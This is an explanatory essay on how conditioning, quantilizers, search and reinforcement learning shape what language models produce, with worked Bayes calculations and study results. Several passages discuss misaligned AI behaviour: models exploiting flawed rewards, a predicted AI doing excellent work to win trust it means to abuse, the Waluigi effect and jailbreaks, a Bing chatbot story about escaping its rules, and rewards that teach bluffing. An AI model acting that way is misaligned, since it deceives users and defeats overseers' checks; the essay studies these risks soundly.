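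The number of examples falls in proportion to $q$, even though the logarithm changes slowly. In a million documents, 10,000 are in the top 1% and only one is in the top millionth. A network asked for the top millionth must therefore either copy that document or extrapolate from lower-quality documents.

A small KL divergence from the original model does not guarantee that a model is safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average score by any amount while keeping this divergence arbitrarily small, by producing outputs with enormous scores slightly more often. If those scores are errors, the model's quality does not improve. Conditioning on a score threshold also satisfies a stricter limit, since it makes no single text more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, where $q$ is the original model's probability of meeting the threshold.

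### Quantilizers and modest requests

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a proposal for safer AI on this limit. Her quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), takes a distribution of ordinary actions, such as ones a person might take, and ranks them by how well they serve a stated goal. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how common the actions are. With $q = 1$ it imitates, and as $q$ approaches zero it picks the highest-ranked action that anyone might take.

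Let $D(a)$ be the original probability of action $a$, $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's probability, and $c(a) \ge 0$ a harm that the stated goal leaves out. Since $Q(a)$ is never more than $D(a)/q$,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the original level, whatever the harm is. If people cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer that uses their top 10% causes it at most once in 100,000 actions, and one that uses their top 1% causes it at most once in 10,000. Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same limit on harm serves the stated goal better.

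The same bound applies to an ideal predictor conditioned on a label, where $q$ is the share of the data with that label. The table compares the gain with the possible harm, using the first example, in which quality and normal error have equal spreads.

| Texts selected by label | Expected quality | Maximum KL divergence (nats) | Maximum factor for any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.56 | 0.7 | 2 |
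| Top 10% | 1.24 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 4.6 | 100 |
| Top millionth | 3.50 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% adds 0.64 to expected quality and multiplies the maximum harm by 10. Going on to the top millionth adds another 1.62 and multiplies the maximum harm by another 10,000. The last column shows the worst case, in which every harmful text has a high label. The actual harm may be much lower, or may even fall as selection tightens, but someone who doesn't know how harm and labels are related can rely only on the maximum.

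The bound assumes that the original behaviour is acceptable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where such a trusted distribution would come from, and warns that tightening the selection can seem to improve performance until it suddenly fails. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the factors multiply, so a series of modest requests can amount to an extreme one. If half of all sentences earn a "good" label, asking for that label 20 times in a row can make a particular 20-sentence passage up to $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely.

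*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the case for quantilizers also depends on what the stated goal omits. A quantilizer has the best guarantee if the omitted part can make an action much worse than it looks but not much better. If the omitted part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the stated reward was a poor guide to real performance. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but the reward measured how far it leaned forward. Quantilizers did better than standard reinforcement learning in all three tasks, because the reinforcement learners exploited the flawed reward. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse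 than imitation on the other two tasks. These results support staying close to demonstrated behaviour, but they do not show that a less selective request works better than a more selective one.

The best level of selection may vary by case. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes true quality rising and then falling as selection gets stronger, and offers a method to stop near the peak. Gui and colleagues used half of their questions to check whether the highest-scoring answers were correct, then limited N where they were not. On the other half, this improved accuracy by about 9 percentage points for the six bad combinations. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts selection for each prompt without needing to know the correct answers. It selects more cautiously when many scores are close to the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail,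 but Kwa and colleagues use the term for something else.

### Who would have written this?

An accurate label can still select the wrong kind of author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as an observation for which the model infers an explanation, and the model's prediction of what follows depends on that explanation. Suppose the prompt reports that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about Hubinger might infer that he went home to his family. If the model has information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

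A request for superhuman work is also an observation, and one possible explanation is that an AI did the work. Suppose that AI systems wrote 1% of all texts and reach some very high standard once in 100 texts, while people reach it once in a million. The share of texts meeting the standard that AI systems wrote is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.01}{0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.000001} \approx 99\%.$$

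An ideal predictor asked for a text of the requested quality will nearly always predict an AI's writing. That may be fine if only competence matters, since the text meets the standard. But an AI that wants to help and one that does excellent work to win trust it means to abuse could both meet that standard. Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly unsafe to ask a powerful model to predict another AI system, because the predicted system may not be safe. They would rather have the model predict the most useful work that people could do.

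If the user asks for a lower standard, which people meet in one text in 1,000 and AI systems in one in 20, only about a third of the qualifying texts are by AI. The user could also ask for a text from before capable AI existed. Suppose half of the human texts have such a date, and one in 1,000 of the AI texts has one because of labelling mistakes. AI systems then wrote about 17% of the texts that have an early date and meet the original standard. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding dates and web addresses to training data to allow this kind of control, but warn that a model may predict that some are false.

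The argument also depends on the model finding AI authorship more plausible than other explanations. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead predict text from a world where human research is further along, which would make an extraordinary paper less surprising. They also suggest filtering the training data to remove information that makes the request implausible, though the model might then learn to predict the filtering. The calculation shows what an ideal predictor would infer from given frequencies, but it does not show that a real network makes this inference about authors.

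### Hoaxes and fiction

A text that seems extraordinary may be a joke, a fraud or a story. Hubinger and colleagues note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a serious book or of an April Fools' Day post. This problem is worst when the request describes what a text claims about itself, since anyone can claim to have solved a famous problem.

Adding evidence to the prompt can make a genuine discovery more likely. Suppose that, among documents claiming a great discovery, 99 are false for every genuine one. If a prompt adds three independent details that are each ten times as common with genuine discoveries, the odds become about 10 to 1 that the discovery is genuine. Hubinger and colleagues suggest details such as technical reviews from other sources, news reports and digitally signed endorsements. But a novelist can invent these too, and a detail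 that is as common in fiction as in real reports leaves the odds unchanged. Lavish praise for the author's genius may be more common in fiction, in which case including it would lower the odds.

They tried two prompts on a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, a research group working on the problem, the model wrote an introduction to a supposed solution. The second prompt evidently changed the kind of document the model predicted. But as they point out, this does not show that the prompt elicited the model's best attempt, because a document can claim to contain a solution without containing one.

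### The Waluigi effect

A request for a very good character might also suggest a villain who is pretending to be good. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* states that after developers train a language model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite from it. The effect is named after Waluigi, the rival of Nintendo's character Luigi. *Waluigi effect*, a wiki page, counts most prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules as examples. It also mentions Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was asked in 2023 for a story about itself and reportedly wrote one in which it wanted to be free of its rules. One proposed cause is a plot common in fiction, in which a seemingly good character turns out to have been evil.

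Bayes' rule explains why such a change could be sudden and hard to reverse. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability to a sincere character and 5% to a pretender, who behaves badly in one reply out of 100. After 100 good replies, the pretender's probability has fallen only to 1.9%, because the pretender usually behaves well too. If the next reply is bad, and a sincere character would write one only once in 100,000 replies, the pretender's probability jumps to 95%. Good replies after that lower it only slowly, because they are still weak evidence of sincerity.

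The same calculation limits the effect. Good behaviour gradually adds evidence that the character is not pretending, so an ideal predictor becomes less likely to switch as a good conversation continues. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* also argues that training for a simple property should not make its opposite easier to elicit if both are already common in the data. For example, a model trained on many polite and many rude letters can already write either kind.

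Jailbreaks are weak evidence that training a model for a good property makes the opposite behaviour easier to provoke, because they show only that a trained model can still misbehave. The models that became malicious after training on insecure code show that a model's character can change quickly, but they were trained on bad data rather than for a good property. A proper test would measure how much prompting it takes to get the opposite behaviour before and after training for the good property.

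### Labels that the network never saw

Bayes' rule is undefined for a label that never occurs in the data, but a neural network still produces an output that depends on its design. If each rating has its own token, a token that never appeared in training keeps its random starting values, so it conveys nothing about quality. If the rating is a number that passes through a function with a maximum, very high ratings may all reach the network as nearly the same value.

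The Allie chess model represents a rating as a blend of a "weak" input and a "strong" one. A rating of 3500 would be 120% strong and −20% weak, a mixture that the model's later layers never had to process in training.

The training data alone doesn't determine how a network responds to a request for a quality absent from that data. Three networks could all play accurately at any requested rating up to 2000 but respond differently to a request for 2500. One might play at 2500, another at 2000, and the third erratically. If no training example has a rating above 2000, all three can have the same training loss. Which one training produces depends on the network's design, the training algorithm and what else the network has learned.

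Words give a language model more information than an isolated number, because it has seen them in other contexts. It may never have read a text by "a physicist better than Einstein", but it has read about physicists, Einstein and people who were better than others at something. It could combine these to infer better physics, or it could reasonably infer that the text is science fiction.

Hubinger and colleagues looked for similar extrapolation using future dates, which no training document can genuinely have. If a model treated a date of 2050 as real, a user might ask it for research from that year. But GPT-3.5 tended to write from the standpoint of the present, even when told otherwise. They also asked an earlier version to judge whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often accepted an article dated before 2022 and rejected the same article with a later date. But it was inconsistent,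 sometimes rejecting an article dated 2050 and accepting the same article dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, such as snow in New York in July.

An earlier example, in which a future date seemed to produce a better answer, was removed after further tests cast doubt on whether the effect was real. The tests were informal and used models that are now old, and judging an article is different from writing one. Still, they show that a network can respond to an unfamiliar label in a way that follows neither the intended meaning nor a steady trend.

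Other evidence is also mixed. Prompting a language model with invented web addresses slightly improved its scores, and one Atari agent, when asked to, scored higher than the best episode in its training data. But a chess model asked to play at ratings below its training range shifted back towards stronger play.

Training might make extrapolation more reliable. Hubinger and colleagues suggest presenting documents in date order, so that the model repeatedly has to predict text from later than anything it has seen. Engineers could similarly introduce better and better work as training proceeds. To test whether the model had learned to extrapolate, they could train it on games by chess players rated up to 2000, ask it to play at 2300, and match it against people with that rating.

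## How much do search and reinforcement learning add to conditioning?

Search and reinforcement learning test a model's own attempts against a reward or a checker, which provides information that conditioning on recorded data lacks. The most impressive recent results come from systems that combine prediction with both, so those results don't show what conditioning alone could achieve.

One such result concerns two old problems in computer science. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points of a network. For decades, the best algorithms took time that grew essentially as $n^2$ and $n^3$, and many researchers assumed that these exponents could not be lowered. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026)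 lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model found the underlying algorithm after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. It worked without human input in a session of 16 million output tokens. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the algorithm.

No source had this answer, so the result meets even the task-by-task standard. Much of the material was already in the literature, though. The algorithm adapts a 1982 method for multiplying matrices so that it skips unneeded operations, and known reductions extend the speed-up to the two problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. The discovery therefore looks like a much harder version of Cunningham's example, in which a model combines what different people wrote down. To find out how much conditioning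 contributed, someone would have to give the same task and the same 16 million tokens to a model trained only to predict text.

### Reward training as Bayes' rule

Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalising it for moving away from the base model, the predictor they started with. If $\pi_0$ is the base model and $r(x)$ is the reward for text $x$, they look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

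$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to maximise becomes

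$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

This is Bayes' rule with the reward in place of a label. If a judge stamped each text "good" with probability $e^{(r(x)-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, then conditioning the base model on that stamp would give exactly $\pi^*$. The formula for Allie's chess search has the same form.

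Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy is right 23% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, 45% if $\beta$ is 0.5, and 94% if $\beta$ is 0.2. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy approaches the base model conditioned on being right. Neither a reward nor a label can raise a probability of zero. In practice, though, language models give almost every text at least a tiny probability, so what matters is how rare the good texts are.

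Conditioning and reinforcement learning get their information from different sources, which the formula doesn't show. A conditioned predictor has to guess which new texts would earn the label, whereas in reinforcement learning a checker scores them. Korbak, Perez and Buckley also separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and either step can fail when the other succeeds.

With no penalty for moving away from the base model, the best policy puts all its probability on the texts with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse, and note that it would happen even with a perfect reward. Real training stops long before that point. Hubinger and colleagues say that stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the base often gives much the same result as an explicit penalty.

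### Trying many times and keeping the best

A program can also condition a model without training it, by generating answers until one passes a check and discarding those that fail. The accepted answers follow the base model's distribution conditioned on passing. If a share $q$ of answers pass, each accepted answer takes $1/q$ attempts on average.

Best-of-$n$ sampling fixes the number of attempts in advance. If each answer passes independently with probability $q$, at least one of $n$ answers passes with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. When $q$ is 1%, the chance that at least one answer passes is 63% with 100 attempts and 95% with 300. Generating that many answers takes 100 and 300 times as much compute as generating one.

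When the check is a score, keeping the best of $n$ only roughly matches conditioning on the top $1/n$ of answers. For large $n$, there is a 37% chance that none of the answers falls in that top fraction. If no two answers tie, the selected answer's distribution differs from the base model's by

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 3.6 nats for 100 attempts, compared with 4.6 for exact conditioning on the top 1%. Each further nat multiplies the number of attempts by about 2.7. Reinforcement learning spends its computing power during training instead, and afterwards the model needs only one attempt per question.

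Repeatedly sampling whole attempts becomes impractical on long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps and the model gets each right half the time. If a program can check only the finished proof, the model will need about a billion attempts. If the program can check every step, the model will need about two tries per step, or 60 in all. A search that evaluates partial work can therefore succeed where best-of-$n$ cannot, as when search added almost 400 rating points to Allie's play against strong opponents. Both methods depend on the check being right, because selecting more strongly on a flawed score can favour outputs that it wrongly rates highly.

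### Does training add ability or concentrate it?

In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model automatically when its final answer matches a known one or its program passes tests. This training greatly improves accuracy. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it teaches the model anything new. They gave base models and versions trained this way many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of $k$ attempts.

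The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more problems within 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes the model find its existing solutions more efficiently but loses some of the rarer ones. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning raised accuracy at every number of attempts.

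A base model might also get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. To check for luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest solvable problems. In one set of 25 problems that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming problems, where code must pass tests and passing by luck is nearly impossible.

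Their measure also favors the base model because it counts a problem as solved even if someone without a checker could not tell which attempt was right. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has a 72% chance of solving it within 256. Training did not enable the model to solve in one attempt everything the base model could solve in 256. With each of the six algorithms they compared, the trained model's single-attempt accuracy stayed more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256.

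The formula for $\pi^*$ also describes these models only loosely. Yue and colleagues left out the penalty for moving away from the base model, as in two earlier recipes. When they added a small penalty, single-attempt accuracy was similar but pass@128 was much lower, even though the penalty is supposed to preserve variety.

### Sharpening a model without training it

If training only concentrates what a base model already does, a better way of sampling might do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample whole answers in proportion to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is the base model's probability for the answer and $\alpha$ is 4. This method, which they call power sampling, uses no rewards, checker or further training.

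Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three answers with probabilities of 20% each. With $\alpha = 4$, token-by-token sharpening chooses the first opening 16% of the time, because the second has a higher total probability of 60%. Power sampling chooses the first opening 84% of the time, because that opening leads to the most likely answer. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a popular first step may lead only to unlikely continuations. But power sampling can also favour a myth with a fixed wording over a truth that people state in several ways, as can any program that picks the most likely text.

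A program cannot compute these probabilities for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes an answer in blocks. After each block, it repeatedly picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything from there on, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

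They compared the method with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which they ran only on mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on MATH500, a mathematics test, and HumanEval, a programming test.

| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
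| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the GRPO training had not covered. Power sampling also solved more mathematics problems than GRPO when both had several attempts at each. The Phi results are weaker evidence about sharpening, because GRPO hardly improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Low temperature alone gave about two thirds of GRPO's gain in mathematics for the first Qwen model, so much of the improvement came from removing noise, which a majority vote also does.

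Tests with harder problems and stronger training gave a different result from Karan and Du's. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that power sampling gave no consistent gain for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 AIME problems. It helped on MATH500, but across three models it recovered only 18% to 27% of what reinforcement learning added. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's result arises because Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured gains from a baseline that already used a fairly low temperature.

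They then generated answers with the base model, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was about 4% of the time. The table also includes some simpler changes to the base model.

| Method on AIME | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
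| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The simplest form of conditioning, starting with "Alright" as the trained model habitually did, recovered about a third of the gain from training. Borrowing tokens from the trained model recovered 90%. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and mechanically inserting a reflective word made performance worse, so the benefit came from making the right choice at the right place.

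With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, while a mixture of the two solved 67.5%. The mixture was significantly better than the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. A trained model can therefore have useful new preferences even if it solves no more problems in 256 attempts than the base model, because the loss of variety can cancel the gain.

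### When training does add ability

*ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) supports this for some artificial programming problems. Its models learned families of problems that the pretrained models had failed to solve no matter how many attempts they were given. Reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy suddenly rose to almost perfect. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows a model's range and that longer training can widen it.

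The clearest explanation of the conflicting results comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled everything the model had learned. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained a small model on artificial word problems that took two to ten operations, and counted an answer as right only if every step was right.

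- On problems of the same length, reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy but not pass@128.
- Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20, which it almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%.
- Skills carried over to a new kind of story only if the model had seen a little of it before. A share of 1% of the pretraining data was enough, but 0.1% was not.

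GRPO's learning rule helps explain why difficulty matters so much. It samples a group of answers to each question and gives answer $i$ the advantage $(r_i - \bar r)/\sigma$, where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model solves a question half the time, 99% of groups of eight will contain both right and wrong answers. That share falls to 8% if it solves the question 1% of the time, and to 0.08% if it solves it once in 10,000 attempts.

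In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) get past this obstacle by using worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they find problems at the edge of what the model can solve in 256 attempts, train it on worked solutions to 20 of them, and then apply reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain did not come from rewards alone, because the worked solutions added outside knowledge.

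Ordinary training can also enable a model to solve new problems without a teacher. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model could not solve in 256 attempts. Training made a fair number of them solvable, but the model also lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. The total number of solvable problems can therefore stay level even when the model has learned to solve new ones.

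Models still have difficulty combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and training rarely led to new strategies. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend a model's ability to chain steps beyond two-part problems to those with three to five parts, but only if the model had seen two-part examples first. This requirement conflicts with earlier work in which models learned to combine skills through rewards alone.

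By late 2026, there was evidence that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems its base model could not solve in hundreds of attempts. But on familiar kinds of problem, it mostly makes the model more reliable at reaching solutions the base model could already find. For instance, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much longer training produced a further, modest improvement in reasoning.

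On long tasks, the two sides disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. In the 30-step proof, raising the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 95% raises the chance of a complete proof from one in a billion to about one in five. The model could already produce each step, but at the lower rate it could not have completed the proof in any practical number of attempts. Most of these studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters and problems with known answers, so they provide only weak evidence about how much training contributed to the 3SUM result.

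### What interaction supplies

A fixed dataset contains no evidence about actions that nobody took. If every recorded player answered an opening with the same move, the labels can't show how another reply would have done. Trying another reply provides that evidence, and a hundred trials are enough to estimate its success rate to within about ten percentage points. AlphaStar improved greatly on its cloned versions after it learned by playing, though it also used far more computing power than they did.

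Interaction also lets a model learn from its own mistakes. Recordings of experts contain few of the situations that a clumsier imitator gets into. Suppose an imitator slips once in 1,000 steps on average and has never seen how to recover. In a task of 1,000 steps, it will be off course 37% of the time on average. If practice has taught it to recover within ten steps, that falls to about 1%. Labels can't teach a model to recover from a slip unless somebody in the data made the same slip and recovered.

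The third benefit is that the training data, unlike a fixed dataset, can change as the model improves. Problems the model could solve only some of the time become routine, and problems it used to fail every time start to produce a mix of successes and failures. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend retesting the model periodically and choosing new problems based on the results.

In much of the training in this debate, the model's only interaction is to submit one answer and receive one mark. Yue and colleagues suggest that this may be why the model discovered so little, and that agents acting over many turns might gain more new experience.

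### Why honesty is harder to train

All these benefits depend on a trustworthy check. For the 3SUM result, Anthropic used a model to write the main proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, so a reader doesn't have to trust the model. No comparable program can verify that a statement matches what a model believes.

Rewards for right answers can discourage honesty. If a right answer earns 1 while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) is about predicting when training with checkable rewards teaches a model to bluff. One remedy is to deduct $c$ points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$. If $c$ is 3, that threshold is 75%.

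In the earlier example of writers who either guessed or admitted ignorance, reinforcement learning has an advantage over conditioning if the marks make guessing earn less on average. A model conditioned on the top mark still guesses, but one trained on rewards also learns from the failed guesses, so it learns to admit ignorance if it can't tell which guesses are right.

This works only on questions with known answers, and honesty matters most where the user has no way to check. Developers can ask people or other models to judge answers the user can't check, but rewards, like labels, can then favour convincing falsehoods. They could also reward a model when its statements under pressure agree with its answers to neutral questions, which is the comparison MASK makes. But a model can earn that reward either by telling the truth under pressure or by repeating the same falsehood when asked neutrally,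 and where nobody knows the right answer, the reward is the same for both.
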